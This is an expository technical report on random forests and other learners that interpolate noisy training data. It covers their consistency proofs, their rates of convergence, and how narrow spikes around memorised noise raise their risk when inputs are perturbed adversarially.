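# Adversarial robustness of interpolating random forests and other overfitting learners

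## Interpolation, random forests and two measures of error

An interpolating estimator is a prediction rule that reproduces every response in its training data exactly, including any random error in them. Statisticians long treated this as a defect. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, quote a nonparametric regression textbook's warning about a procedure whose result "interpolates the data and hence is not a reasonable estimate". But machine learning practitioners often train deep neural networks, boosted ensembles and random forests until the training error is zero or close to it, and the resulting models can predict new cases well even when many of the training labels are wrong.

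A random forest, a method Leo Breiman proposed in 2001, averages many randomised decision trees. If every tree grows until it has isolated each training point, the forest can interpolate too. Such a forest's accuracy on ordinary new data is a separate question from how it behaves when somebody may shift each new input slightly, choosing the shift that does the most harm. Researchers call inputs altered this way adversarial examples. They are best known from image classifiers, where changing a single pixel can cause a wrong prediction.

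### The regression model and the standard risk

Most of the theory rests on one set-up, which Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, lay out in full. An input X is a point in the unit cube [0,1]^d, so d is the number of features, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The density of X lies between two positive constants, which rules out regions of the cube where data almost never fall. The response is

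Y = f*(X) + ξ,

where f* is the true regression function, meaning the average response at each input, and ξ is noise with mean zero. The noise is Gaussian with variance σ², or has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. A statistician sees n independent pairs (X_i, Y_i) and builds from them an estimate f̂ of f*.

The standard risk of the estimate is its expected squared distance from the truth at a fresh input:

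R(f̂, f*) = E[f̂(X) − f*(X)]².

The expectation is over both the training sample and the fresh X. Error is measured against f* itself; measuring it against a fresh noisy Y would add σ² to every estimator's error without changing how the estimators compare. An estimator is consistent if its standard risk tends to zero as n grows.

How quickly the risk can fall depends on how smooth f* is. The usual way to specify smoothness is the Hölder class with smoothness β and constant L. For β up to 1, it contains the bounded functions that satisfy |f*(x) − f*(z)| ≤ L‖x − z‖^β for all pairs of inputs. At β = 1 these are the Lipschitz functions, which cannot change by more than L per unit of distance. For larger β, let k be the largest integer strictly below β. The function must have bounded derivatives up to order k, and its order-k derivatives must satisfy the same kind of inequality with exponent β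 − k.

The best achievable worst-case risk over this class shrinks in proportion to n^(−2β/(2β+d)), which is called the minimax rate. For a Lipschitz function of one feature, the rate is n^(−2/3), and halving the risk takes about 2.8 times as much data. With ten features, the rate is n^(−1/6), and halving the risk takes 64 times as much data.

### How a tree predicts and how a forest averages

A regression tree cuts the cube into boxes and predicts the average response in each box. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (Biau and Scornet, 2015) gives the full procedure for the trees in Breiman's forests. The algorithm starts with the whole cube as one cell. For each candidate cut, defined by a feature and a threshold, it computes how much the variance of the responses in the cell would fall if each side had its own mean. It makes the cut with the largest reduction, placing the threshold midway between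 two neighbouring data points, and then repeats the process in each new cell. For example, suppose a cell holds four points whose responses, in order along one feature, are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their variance is 1/4, and a cut in the middle reduces it to zero, so the algorithm chooses that cut.

Splitting stops when a cell holds fewer points than a preset number. The final cells are the leaves, and the prediction at x is the mean response in the leaf that contains x.

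A fully grown tree is split until each leaf holds one training point or only identical responses. With continuous noise, no two responses are equal, so every leaf holds exactly one point. The tree therefore returns Y_i at X_i and a single noisy response everywhere else. More data make the leaves smaller but do not add points to them, so the noise does not average out within a tree, and a fully grown tree is generally not consistent.

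Averaging over trees can do what averaging within a leaf no longer does, provided the trees differ. Breiman's forest has two devices for this:

- Bootstrap: each tree trains on n points drawn with replacement from the n available. Some points appear more than once, and about a third do not appear at all.
- Random choice of split features: at each cell the algorithm searches for the best cut among a random subset of the features only.

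Common software packages set these parameters differently. Biau and Scornet report that the R package randomForest grows 500 trees by default, tries a third of the features at each split, and in regression does not split cells with fewer than five points. In Python, the documentation of scikit-learn's *RandomForestRegressor* gives a default of 100 fully grown trees, with the bootstrap on and all features available at every split. Almost all the variety in that default forest therefore comes from the bootstrap. A user who switches off only the bootstrap gets 100 copies of practically the same tree, since the trees can then differ only through ties between equally good splits. A forest that interpolates and still has varied trees needs the bootstrap off and a smaller subset of features at each split.

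Whatever the settings, a regression forest's prediction is a weighted average of the training responses,

f̂(x) = W_1(x)Y_1 + … + W_n(x)Y_n,

with weights that are never negative and that sum to one. Each tree divides its vote equally among the training points in the leaf of x, and W_i(x) is the average share that point i receives. The weight of a point's own response in the prediction at that same point is its leverage.

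Arnould, Boyer and Scornet (2022), in *Is interpolation benign for random forest regression?*, show that a forest interpolates when its trees are fully grown and all use the whole sample. Every tree returns Y_i at X_i, so their average does too, and every leverage equals one. As x moves away from X_i, the trees begin to differ in which training point shares a leaf with x. The weight then spreads over several responses, and their errors start to cancel. It is harder to determine whether they cancel fast enough for consistency, but Arnould and colleagues do so for one simplified forest.

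The usual bootstrap breaks exact interpolation in regression. For each training point (X_i, Y_i), about a third of the trees are grown on samples that omit it. Those trees predict some neighbour's response at X_i, which pulls the forest's prediction away from Y_i. In classification by majority vote, a large bootstrapped forest of fully grown trees can still fit every label, including wrong ones, because nearly two thirds of the trees have the point in their samples and predict its label.

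### Degrees of interpolation and kinds of overfitting

Exact interpolation means f̂(X_i) = Y_i for every i. Peng and Yang also work with a graded version. An estimator δ-interpolates if it comes within δ of every training response:

max over i of |f̂(X_i) − Y_i| ≤ δ.

Exact interpolation is the case δ = 0. The effect of a larger δ depends on the noise. The true function f* misses each response by |ξ_i|, so once δ exceeds the largest |ξ_i| in the sample, f* meets the condition, and an estimate can meet it without fitting the noise. With 1,000 points and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the largest |ξ_i| is usually between 3 and 4. With a tolerance of 0.1 on the same data, the estimate has to fit the noise at almost every point.

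The oldest interpolator is the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts the response at x to be that of the closest training point. In regression, the closest point gets arbitrarily near to x as n grows, so f* takes nearly the same value at both. But the prediction still includes the noise in that point's response, so the standard risk converges to σ² rather than zero.

That is neither success nor collapse, and Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, gave the middle ground a name. They sort learning procedures by what happens to the error as n grows with the dimension fixed. In terms of the standard risk:

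| Kind of overfitting | Limit of the standard risk | An interpolating example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | zero | kernel smoothing whose weights become infinite at the training points |
| Tempered | positive and finite | 1-nearest neighbour; straight lines drawn between neighbouring points |
| Catastrophic | infinite | a polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points |

Classification error is bounded, so Mallinar and colleagues call a classification rule "catastrophic" only if it ends up no better than random guessing. Their experiments place standard deep networks in the middle row. When they trained networks to zero training error on images of animals and vehicles, some with flipped labels, test error rose with the share of flipped labels and did not vanish as the training set grew.

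Training error does not show which row a method belongs to. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, compared several learners on 4,096 points with one informative feature, sixteen irrelevant ones and labels flipped with probability 0.1 or 0.2. All had a training error of 0.001. On new data, error exceeded the best possible by 0.005 for a random forest, 0.125 for 1-nearest neighbour and 0.131 for a single full-depth tree. The task is artificial, and irrelevant features suit averaging over trees particularly well, but the gap between one deep tree and a forest is why interpolating forests are worth studying.

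A single method can also show all three kinds of overfitting, depending on one parameter. *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir, 2025) studies a classifier in which every training point votes for its own label with weight 1/distance^a. The weight is infinite at distance zero, so the rule interpolates for every positive a. When a equals the dimension d, overfitting is benign. When a is larger, the few nearest points decide the vote and overfitting is tempered, because the rule errs only in sizeable regions around wrong labels. When a is smaller, distant points outweigh near ones and overfitting is catastrophic, because the rule can miss the shape of the true function even when hardly any labels are wrong.

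Barzilai and colleagues call this last case catastrophic. By their definition, overfitting is catastrophic if, for some true function, the error stays above a constant that does not depend on the noise level. They adopt this definition because the original one can classify a predictor as tempered rather than catastrophic even if it is constant everywhere outside the training set.

How harmful overfitting is also depends on how error is measured. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) cites a result on two-layer networks that interpolate noisy one-dimensional data with the smallest possible weights. Their overfitting is tempered in absolute error but catastrophic in squared error, which counts rare large mistakes more heavily. Measuring error under an adversary gives rare mistakes much more weight than squared error does.

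### The adversarial risk

Let an adversary move the fresh input X to any point x' of the cube within distance r. The adversarial risk is

R_r(f̂, f*) = E sup over x' within r of X of [f̂(x') − f*(X)]².

The formula evaluates the estimator at x' but compares the result with f* at the original X. The supremum assumes that the adversary fully knows the estimate and the true function, but not the fresh noise. Distance can be measured in the Euclidean norm, which limits the total movement, or in the maximum norm, which lets every feature move by up to r at once. At r = 0 the formula equals the standard risk.

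Part of this risk remains even when the estimator fits no noise. Suppose the adversary can move two inputs u and v to the same point x'. The estimator makes a single prediction at x', so it must miss either f*(u) or f*(v) by at least |f*(u) − f*(v)|/2. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (Peng and Yang, 2024) uses this to show that any estimator's largest absolute error over the cube is at least half the greatest difference in f* between inputs that the adversary can move to the same point. For f*(x) = x on an interval, this lower bound is r.

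For the squared risk, Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, separate the two influences with the inequality

R_r(f̂, f*) ≤ 2 E sup [f̂(x') − f*(x')]² + 2 E sup [f*(x') − f*(X)]²,

where both suprema run over x' within r of X. The last term is the true function's own variation and is the same for every estimator. The term before it is the estimator's worst error anywhere near X, and that is where interpolation can do damage.

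Many papers instead define robustness by comparing f̂(x') with the noisy response Y, which adds at most the average size of the noise to the absolute error. TRADES, a widely used training method for robust networks, minimises ordinary error plus the change in the prediction under attack. Peng and Yang prove that, with squared loss and equal weight on the two parts, R_r is between one fifth and twice the expected value of this objective after the noise variance is subtracted from it. R_r therefore converges to zero exactly when that difference does.

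The attacks considered here alter inputs that arrive after training. Poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data instead, have a separate theory that is outside the subject of this report. The training responses below contain random errors that nobody planted, but an adversary can exploit an estimator that has memorised them.

An interpolating estimator can have low standard risk and high adversarial risk. Let f* be zero on the interval [0,1], so that predicting zero everywhere has zero risk by both measures. Suppose 1,000 training points are drawn uniformly at random from the interval, and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An estimator that equals the observed response within one millionth of each training point and zero everywhere else interpolates the data. It is nonzero on about 0.2% of the interval, so its standard risk is about 0.002. An adversary who can move an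 input by up to 0.001 can reach a nonzero region from about 86% of the interval, so the adversarial risk is about 0.86.

Belkin and colleagues suggested in 2018 that real adversarial examples may arise in this way, because random inputs hardly ever land in the small regions around mislabelled points, while a targeted search finds them easily. The spikes in the calculation can be made as narrow as desired, but the width of a forest's spikes depends on the cuts its trees make. We still need to find out how much an adversary gains from a forest's spikes and how much of that gain remains once the forest smooths.

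## Proofs that forests and local averages can fit noise and still converge

Spikes are a separate problem only if the forest is accurate everywhere else, so we consider the standard risk first. For the simplest case, a single feature, Belkin and colleagues describe two training points x₁ < x₂ with responses 0 and 1. A tree that fits both points needs one cut, at some t between them, and predicts 0 to the left of t and 1 to the right. If each tree draws its t uniformly from the gap, the share of trees that predict 1 at x equals the fraction of the gap to the left of x. The forest's prediction therefore rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. With more training points, the same thing happens in every gap, so an infinite forest of such trees interpolates linearly between neighbouring responses.

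These lines remove some of the noise. At a fraction u of the way across a gap, the prediction puts weight 1 − u on the response to the left and u on the one to the right, so the noise variance there is σ²[(1 − u)² + u²]. Its average over the gap is 2σ²/3, compared with σ² for a single tree. More data does not lower this average, because each prediction still uses only two responses, however narrow the gaps become.

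Belkin and colleagues extend straight-line interpolation to more features by dividing the space into simplices (triangles, when d = 2) with training points at the corners. For uniformly distributed inputs, they prove that the limiting risk of this rule is at most 2σ²/(d + 2). This bound falls from 2σ²/3 with one feature to σ²/6 with ten, but it does not establish consistency.

To be consistent, a forest has to average over a number of responses that grows with n. Arnould and colleagues examine which of a series of forests do this. They assume the inputs are uniform on the cube, and most of their results concern an infinite forest, the limit as the number of trees grows.

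### Centered forests and their empty leaves

A centered tree picks a feature at random, cuts the cell in half at that feature's midpoint, and repeats this in each half. After k rounds it has 2^k leaves of equal volume. The cuts don't depend on the data, so two training points can end up in the same leaf. To separate all n points with high probability, the tree needs far more than n² leaves, for the same reason that 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday likely. With 1,000 points and 2^20 (about a million) leaves, the probability that at least two points share a leaf is still 0.38.

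Arnould and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker condition, mean interpolation, under which each tree has at least n leaves, so a leaf holds at most one point on average. A centered forest is still inconsistent under this condition, and more generally whenever the number of leaves is at least a fixed multiple of n, unless f* is zero. With n leaves, a new input lands in an empty leaf with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 0.37, and the tree predicts 0 there. If f* equals 1 everywhere and the responses contain no noise, the forest therefore predicts about 0.63 on average, however large the sample. With n² leaves, nearly all of them are empty and the prediction at a new input is close to 0.

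One repair is to average, at each x, only over the trees whose leaf there contains data. Arnould and colleagues call this the void-free forest. They prove that it is consistent when the responses have no noise and log₂ n cuts lead to each leaf. Its error then falls roughly as n^(2 log₂(1 − 1/(2d))), which is n^(−0.30) for d = 5 features. They leave open whether it is consistent under noise, because its weights involve dividing by the share of trees with a non-empty leaf at x, and they could not bound the resulting variance.

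The kernel forest deals with empty leaves in another way. It collects every training point that shares a leaf with x in at least one tree and averages their responses, weighting each point by the number of trees in which it shares that leaf. An empty leaf adds nothing to the sum or to the weights. For a Lipschitz f*, Gaussian noise and more than five features, Arnould and colleagues prove that the kernel forest is consistent under mean interpolation. The slowest part of their bound on the risk is proportional to

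(log₂ n)^(−(d−5)/6) · (log₂ log₂ n)^(d/3).

With six features, this expression does not begin to fall until n exceeds 2^160,000, so the theorem establishes the limit but gives no information about samples of realistic size. Shallower trees have a much better guarantee, n^(−1/(3 + d log 2)), or about n^(−0.14) for six features, but their leaves hold many points. Even at the greater depth, the leaves hold one point only on average, so the kernel forest does not fit every response.

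### Median forests, which interpolate exactly

A forest can avoid empty leaves if its trees cut at the median of the data. A median tree also picks its features at random, but it places each cut midway between the two middle training points in the cell. Every cut halves the number of points, so if n is a power of two, each leaf holds exactly one point after log₂ n rounds. Each tree then fits every response, and so does the forest. The cuts depend on the inputs but not on the noisy responses, which keeps the mathematics manageable.

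For any f* with bounded partial derivatives, Arnould and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5.1 that the infinite median forest satisfies

R(f̂, f*) ≤ C₁ d (Σ_ℓ ‖∂_ℓ f*‖²) (1 − 3/(4d))^(log₂ n) + σ² C₂ (log₂ n)^(−(d−1)/2).

Here ‖∂_ℓ f*‖ is the steepest slope of f* along feature ℓ, C₁ is a fixed number and C₂ depends only on d. With two or more features, both terms tend to zero. The authors present this as the first proof that a random forest can fit noisy responses exactly and still be consistent.

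The first term bounds the squared bias, the error that would remain if the responses had no noise. It arises because the training point in the leaf of x is not at x itself. The resulting error is at most the slope of f* times the length of the leaf, added up over the features. A cut falls on a given feature with probability 1/d, and it then halves the leaf along that feature, which reduces the squared length to a quarter. On average, each cut multiplies the squared length by

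(1 − 1/d) + 1/(4d) = 1 − 3/(4d),

and log₂ n cuts give the factor in the theorem. Much of the proof deals with a complication: a cut at the median halves the number of points exactly, but the length only approximately.

The second term is the noise variance. In a forest of fully grown trees, the weight W_i(x) is the share of trees that return Y_i at x. The prediction averages the responses with these weights, so if the errors are independent with variance σ², this term equals σ² Σ W_i(x)². If we draw two trees at random, W_i(x)² is the probability that both return Y_i, so Σ W_i(x)² is the probability that they return the same response. In a forest of identical trees, this probability is one and no noise cancels. If two trees almost never return the same response, nearly all the noise cancels, even though each tree returns a single unaveraged response.

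How often two median trees agree depends mainly on how they divide their cuts among the features. Suppose d = 2 and n = 1,024, so that ten cuts lead to each leaf. If a tree makes five cuts along each feature around x, its leaf there is roughly a square with sides of 1/32. If another tree makes eight cuts along the first feature and two along the second, its leaf is a strip of about 1/256 by 1/4, which usually contains a different training point. Two trees divide ten cuts the same way with probability 0.18. With about a million points, there are 20 cuts and the probability falls to 0.13.

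With d features, d − 1 of the counts can vary freely, each by an amount of order √(log₂ n). Two trees therefore match on all of them with probability of order (log₂ n)^(−(d−1)/2), which is the rate in the theorem. With a single feature, the exponent is zero and all median trees are identical, so the forest removes no noise.

Arnould and colleagues also let the number of features d grow with n, and they show that the variance tends to zero if d grows faster than (log₂ n)². With that many features, two trees seldom cut along any of the same ones on the way to a given training point. For 1,024 points and 1,000 features, the probability that they share none is at least 0.90. The bias is then harder to control, because ten cuts can shorten a leaf along at most ten of the 1,000 features. It stays under control only if f* depends weakly on each feature, for instance if f* is a linear function whose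 coefficients shrink as d grows.

### How slowly the noise averages out

With five features, the variance term for the median forest is proportional to 1/(log₂ n)². The minimax rate for Lipschitz functions of five features is n^(−2/7). The table shows both as the sample grows, scaled to equal 1 at n = 1,024.

| Sample size n | Variance term of the median forest | Minimax rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2^10 (1,024) | 1 | 1 |
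| 2^20 (about a million) | 1/4 | about 1/7 |
| 2^40 (about a trillion) | 1/16 | about 1/380 |

At the minimax rate, reducing the risk by a factor of four always takes 128 times as much data, but reducing the median forest's variance term by the same factor requires squaring the sample size. Overfitting can therefore be formally benign and still slow learning severely.

Only the rates in Theorem 5.1 are informative. With five features, both constants exceed 10^35, so the theorem gives no usable error estimate at any sample size.

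Much of the slow convergence comes from the final cuts. Arnould and colleagues cite Jason Klusowski's result for forests of median trees that stop after (1 − α) log₂ n cuts. For small enough α, the risk of such a forest falls as n^(−α), a power of n rather than a power of log n. With α = 0.1 and about a million training points, each leaf holds four points instead of one.

Placing the random cuts more cleverly cannot remove the logarithm. Yi Lin and Yongho Jeon proved this in 2006, and Biau and Devroye (2010), in *On the layered nearest neighbour estimate, the bagged nearest neighbour estimate*, restate the result with a short proof. They call X_i a layered nearest neighbour of x if the box with x and X_i at opposite corners contains no other training point. If each leaf of a tree is a box with one training point, the leaf that contains x and X_i also contains the whole box between them, so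 X_i must be a layered nearest neighbour of x. The forest can therefore average only over the layered nearest neighbours of x, however its trees place their cuts.

If x has L of them, the weights are spread over L points and sum to one, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/L. The noise variance is then at least σ²/L. Writing L_n(x) for the number of layered nearest neighbours, the proof gives

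E[f̂(x) − f*(x)]² ≥ σ² / E L_n(x), where E L_n(x) ≈ 2^d (log n)^(d−1) / (d − 1)!

for large n, with log denoting the natural logarithm. This bound covers every forest whose fully grown trees use the whole sample and choose their cuts without the responses, provided that the noise variance is the same everywhere. With three features, the number of neighbours grows as (log n)², which only quadruples between a thousand and a million points. The exponent d − 1 is twice the one in Theorem 5.1, so the lower bound leaves some room for a faster interpolating forest, but none for one whose risk falls as a power of n.

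Biau and Devroye mention two ways to avoid the bound. A forest can keep a growing number of points in each leaf, or it can train each tree on a small random subsample, but in either case it no longer interpolates.

The count of layered nearest neighbours also depends on the inputs having a density. Biau and Devroye consider two features that are always equal, so all the data lie on the diagonal of the square. An input on the diagonal has at most two layered nearest neighbours, one on each side, at every sample size. A forest of trees fully grown on the whole sample therefore averages at most two responses and keeps at least half of the noise variance. Duplicating a feature raises d from one to two without reducing the variance.

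### When deep forests need subsampling

An earlier paper, *When do random forests fail?* (2018), seems to contradict Theorem 5.1. Tang, Garreau and von Luxburg argue there that forests of deep trees can be inconsistent unless each tree trains on a subsample. They prove that a forest whose cuts do not depend on the responses cannot be consistent unless the expected value of Σ W_i(X)² tends to zero, where W_i(X) is the weight the forest gives to training point i when predicting at X. They call this condition diversity. For fully grown trees, it means that the probability of two randomly drawn trees predicting from the same training point must tend to zero as the sample grows.

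Tang and colleagues identify two kinds of deep tree that violate diversity without subsampling:

- Trees that, at ever larger sample sizes, keep a fresh input and its nearest training point in the same leaf with probability at least ε. If a leaf holds at most n₀ points, the nearest point has an average weight of at least ε/n₀, and its noise never disappears. Trees that cut along random directions have this property for suitable constant leaf sizes, which also makes them good tools for finding nearest neighbours.
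- Fully grown trees whose leaves have, with positive probability, a diameter no larger than a constant times n^(−1/d). All such leaves around x lie within a ball that contains a bounded number of training points on average, so the trees have only a few responses to choose from.

The opposite extreme, training each tree on a fixed number of points while n grows, also fails because the leaves do not shrink and the forest cannot capture the detail of f*.

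Arnould and colleagues reply that nobody has shown the small-diameter condition to hold for interpolating median forests. Their theorem establishes that these forests are consistent, so the condition must fail. It fails because a median leaf has a diameter of order n^(−1/d) only if the cuts divide almost equally among the features, and the probability of that tends to zero. Most leaves are long in some directions and thin in others. The long directions differ from tree to tree, so the trees reach different training points. The warning from Tang and colleagues therefore applies to trees with compact leaves, but it does not show that every deep forest needs subsampling.

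### The interpolation area and Breiman's forest

The interpolation area is the set of inputs where the forest's prediction depends on a single training response. The squared error there stays of order σ², so the area's volume must tend to zero for the forest to be consistent.

For an infinite forest, Arnould and colleagues bound this volume by considering all possible cuts. Each training point X_i sits in a small box that no tree cuts. In Breiman's forest, the sides of this box lie midway between X_i and the next training points along each feature. Neighbouring values of a feature are about 1/n apart on average, so the box is about 1/n wide. Its volume is about n^(−d), and the n boxes together occupy about n^(−(d−1)).

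This is their bound for Breiman's forest without the bootstrap, up to a factor just below one. It requires every cut to have a positive probability, which holds if the algorithm considers a single random feature at each split. For median forests the bound is 2(2/n)^(d−1). With 1,000 training points and three features, the area averages at most one millionth of the cube for Breiman's forest and eight millionths for the median forest.

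An area this small adds almost nothing to the standard risk, but an adversary only needs to move an input far enough to reach it. In the same example, about half of random inputs lie within 0.055 of their nearest training point, if we ignore the edges of the cube. An adversary with that radius can therefore move about half of all inputs to a point where the forest reproduces a noisy response.

A vanishing interpolation area does not guarantee consistency either. In the one-dimensional forest with uniformly drawn cuts, the area consists only of the training points and has zero volume, yet the risk stays at 2σ²/3. So the bound for Breiman's forest, though encouraging, does not show that the forest is consistent when it interpolates, and Arnould and colleagues do not prove that it is. In their simulations, its risk kept falling as n grew, which suggests that it is consistent.

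Two steps of the argument for median forests fail for Breiman's algorithm, which chooses cuts that reduce the variance of the responses. The weights then depend on the noise, so the noise variance is no longer σ² Σ W_i(x)². The bias is also harder to control, because cuts chosen from noisy responses may leave a leaf wide along a relevant feature, and a leaf's depth can range from about log₂ n to about n.

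The available consistency proofs for related forests avoid the problem by giving up interpolation. Scornet, Biau and Vert (2014), in *Consistency of random forests*, analyse Breiman-type trees on additive regression functions and use subsampling to make the trees differ enough for x to share leaves with many data points across the forest. Scornet (2014), in *On the asymptotics of random forests*, allows one point per leaf in trees that cut near quantiles of the data. But each tree trains on a vanishing fraction of the sample, so any given training point is missing from nearly all trees and the forest does not fit that point's response.

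*Consistency of Honest Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2026) covers honest trees, which use separate data to choose the cuts and to compute the leaf averages. It derives the consistency of the forest from that of its individual trees, so the proof excludes leaves with a single noisy response. Whether forests with Breiman's cuts are consistent when each tree is fully grown on the whole sample appears to remain an open question.

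### Local averages that interpolate at the optimal rate

In a median forest, depth controls both whether the forest interpolates and how many responses it averages. Exact interpolation fixes the depth at log₂ n, leaving nothing to tune. Other local averages can interpolate at any degree of smoothing, and some reach the minimax rate.

The 1-nearest-neighbour rule fits the noise but does not converge to f*, and its risk stays near σ². Devroye (1978) remarks in *The uniform convergence of nearest neighbor regression function estimators* that one cannot reasonably expect the rule to approach f*(x) unless the response at x has no noise.

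The Hilbert kernel, which averages the responses with weights 1/‖x − X_i‖^d, does better. It is the benign case of the distance-weighted vote described earlier. *Benign overfitting and adaptive nonparametric regression* (Chhor, Sigalla and Tsybakov, 2022) traces the idea to Donald Shepard, who used it in 1968 to interpolate data in two dimensions. In 1998 Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Adam Krzyżak, unaware of Shepard's work, proved that the estimate is consistent in any dimension.

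The exponent d makes each training point's weight fall with distance from x just fast enough to offset the growing number of points in shells farther out. The points between distances t and 2t therefore have about the same total weight for every t, until t is so small that hardly any points are that close to x. As n grows, the average includes more of these shells, and the nearest point's share of the weight slowly declines.

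This estimate has two weaknesses. First, Belkin and colleagues point out that at any fixed x it almost surely fails to converge as data accumulate, even if f* is constant. Occasionally, a new training point lands so close to x that its response dominates the prediction. These events become rarer, so the estimate can still be consistent on average. Second, the degree of smoothing cannot be adjusted. A kernel estimate normally divides all distances by a bandwidth h, but with the Hilbert kernel this multiplies every weight by h^d, which cancels when the weights are normalised. Chhor and colleagues note that it remains unclear whether the estimate attains any particular convergence rate.

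Belkin and colleagues avoid both the slow balance and the missing bandwidth by using only the k nearest neighbours of x and a milder singularity. The weight of X_i is

(‖x − X_i‖ / ρ)^(−δ), with 0 < δ < d/2,

where ρ is the distance from x to its (k+1)-th nearest neighbour. For uniform inputs on a reasonably regular set and a function with Hölder smoothness β, their Theorem 4.3 bounds the risk by

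L² E[ρ^(2β)] + σ² (k e^(−k/4) + d / (c₀(d − 2δ)k)),

where σ² is the largest noise variance and c₀ depends on the shape of the set. The first part is the bias, which is of order (k/n)^(2β/d), and the second is the variance, of order 1/k. Choosing k = n^(2β/(2β+d)) balances them and gives the minimax rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)), which this paper establishes for β up to 1.

The condition δ < d/2 keeps the average of the squared weights finite, so that a single very close neighbour does not dominate too often. Interpolating then worsens only the constant, not the rate. With five features, raising δ from 0 (an ordinary average of k neighbours) to 1 increases the factor d/(d − 2δ) from 1 to 5/3. For an interpolating forest, the penalty is a power of log n instead of a constant factor.

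These spikes are also narrow. With five features, a Lipschitz function and about a million training points, the formula gives k ≈ 52. A training point's response outweighs those of the other neighbours combined only within a distance of about ρ/64 from that point. Together, these regions occupy about one part in 20 million of the input space. Everywhere else, the estimate behaves much like an ordinary nearest-neighbour average.

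A weighted average cannot take advantage of a very smooth f*, because it treats the function as roughly constant around x. Chhor and colleagues use a local polynomial instead. At each x, they fit it by weighted least squares to the training points within a distance h and use its value at x as the prediction. The degree is the largest integer below β, and h is proportional to n^(−1/(2β+d)). One suitable weight is ‖u‖^(−a) (1 − ‖u‖) for ‖u‖ < 1 and zero beyond, where u = (X_i − x)/h and 0 < a < d/2. As x approaches X_i, the weight on that point grows without limit, which forces the polynomial through Y_i.

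Chhor and colleagues prove that this estimator, with extreme predictions truncated, reaches the minimax rate for every β > 0. It is continuous and fits all the responses unless some neighbourhood has too few points, or points too badly placed, to determine a polynomial. The probability of such a sample falls exponentially in n^(2β/(2β+d)). They also combine estimators of this type into one that adapts to an unknown β, up to any chosen maximum. Interpolation therefore need not worsen the rate of the standard risk at any level of smoothness.

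All these estimators smooth first and then match the training responses in very small regions. Nikolaou applies an extreme version of this idea to classification, with a learner that stores the training set. If a new input matches a training input, the learner predicts the stored label. Otherwise it takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same value of the informative feature. As the number of irrelevant binary features grows, new inputs almost never match training inputs, and the error approaches the best possible. On the 4,096-point task described earlier, the learner's error exceeded the best possible by 0.001, a smaller excess than the random forest's.

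Kernel regression allows the same separation in a continuous space. Haas and colleagues described spiky-smooth kernels for this purpose in 2023. Such a kernel is the sum of a smooth kernel k and ρ times a kernel s, where ρ is now a small positive number. The kernel s equals one when its two inputs coincide and is practically zero unless they are extremely close. Let K be the matrix of values k(X_i, X_j). If s is narrow enough to separate the training points, the combined kernel's matrix is K + ρI, where I is the identity matrix. The interpolating estimate of smallest norm is then

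f̂(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x, X_i) + ρ Σ_i α_i s(x, X_i), with α = (K + ρI)^(−1) Y.

The first sum is kernel ridge regression with penalty ρ, which smooths the noise. The residual of this smooth fit at each training point X_i is ρα_i, and the narrow kernel adds a spike of exactly that height. The spike can be arbitrarily narrow without changing the estimate elsewhere.

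## Experiments on why deep forests predict well

Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015) argue in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* that averaging gives random forests a shape similar to that of a spiky-smooth kernel, where the designer adds the spikes deliberately. Each deep tree fits the noisy points in its sample, and the regions it gets wrong as a result tend to be thin strips. The strips differ from tree to tree, so a majority vote keeps the wrong label only in the small area where most of them overlap.

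Wyner and colleagues call such a classifier "spiked-smooth". They also make the stronger claim that these methods work "not in spite, but because of interpolation". If a tree can adapt to a noisy point within a tiny region, it doesn't have to change its predictions elsewhere, whereas a single noisy point tilts the whole of a straight line fitted to the same data.

### Forests on data with wrong labels

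One simulation used 400 training points spread over the unit square, with no signal in their labels. A random 80 of the points were labelled −1 and the rest +1, so the best rule predicts +1 everywhere. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule predicted +1 on 79% of the square, and a forest of 500 trees did on 94%. AdaBoost, which grows trees in sequence and gives more weight to points that earlier trees misclassified, predicted +1 on 87%.

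The forest's errors cover 6% of the square, or an area of 0.00075 per mislabelled point. A square patch of that area would be 0.027 wide, compared with 0.051 for the nearest-neighbour rule. Averaging therefore removes more than two thirds of the damaged area but only about half of its width. With more features, the area almost vanishes. When trained on 5,000 points with 20 features and 1,000 wrong labels, the forest disagreed with the best rule at only one of 10,000 random test points.

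In a third simulation, the correct label depends on whether a point lies inside a circle, and each training label is wrong with probability 0.1, so no rule can have an error below 0.10. The forest and AdaBoost had errors of about 0.13, a single pruned tree 0.18 and the nearest-neighbour rule 0.20. The pruned tree had too few leaves to trace a circle with cuts parallel to the axes.

Results on real data were similar. Wyner and colleagues trained classifiers to tell nasal from oral vowels in 5,404 recordings, then flipped 100 training labels and retrained the classifiers. The forest's test error rose from 9.4% to 10.0%, and the nearest-neighbour rule's from 10.5% to 12.6%. On five other datasets with 5% of the labels flipped, the forest's error rose by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. The nearest-neighbour rule's error rose by 1.5 to 2.7 points on four of them, and the rule did as well as the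 forest on the fifth.

These results show that a forest can fit wrong labels with little loss of accuracy on average, but not that fitting them makes the forest accurate, because none of the comparisons includes a forest of shallower trees. Wyner and colleagues varied tree depth in AdaBoost. In a simulation with five features, AdaBoost with single-cut trees disagreed with the best rule at 141 of 1,000 test points, compared with 116 for trees of up to 256 leaves. But AdaBoost builds each tree in response to the earlier ones, so this result may not carry over to forests.

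### Random features and the strength of the signal

Mentch and Zhou (2019) reject the interpolation account in *Randomization as Regularization*. They point out that the usual bootstrapped regression forest does not interpolate, so interpolation cannot explain its accuracy. They add that even a classification forest may have too few trees to fit every label. With 100 trees, each training point has about a 0.5% chance of being missing from at least half of the bootstrap samples, so a set of 1,000 points will nearly always include a few that are. With 500 trees, as in the simulations above, the chance is about one in a billion. The objection is strong for regression but weak against the experiments of Wyner and colleagues.

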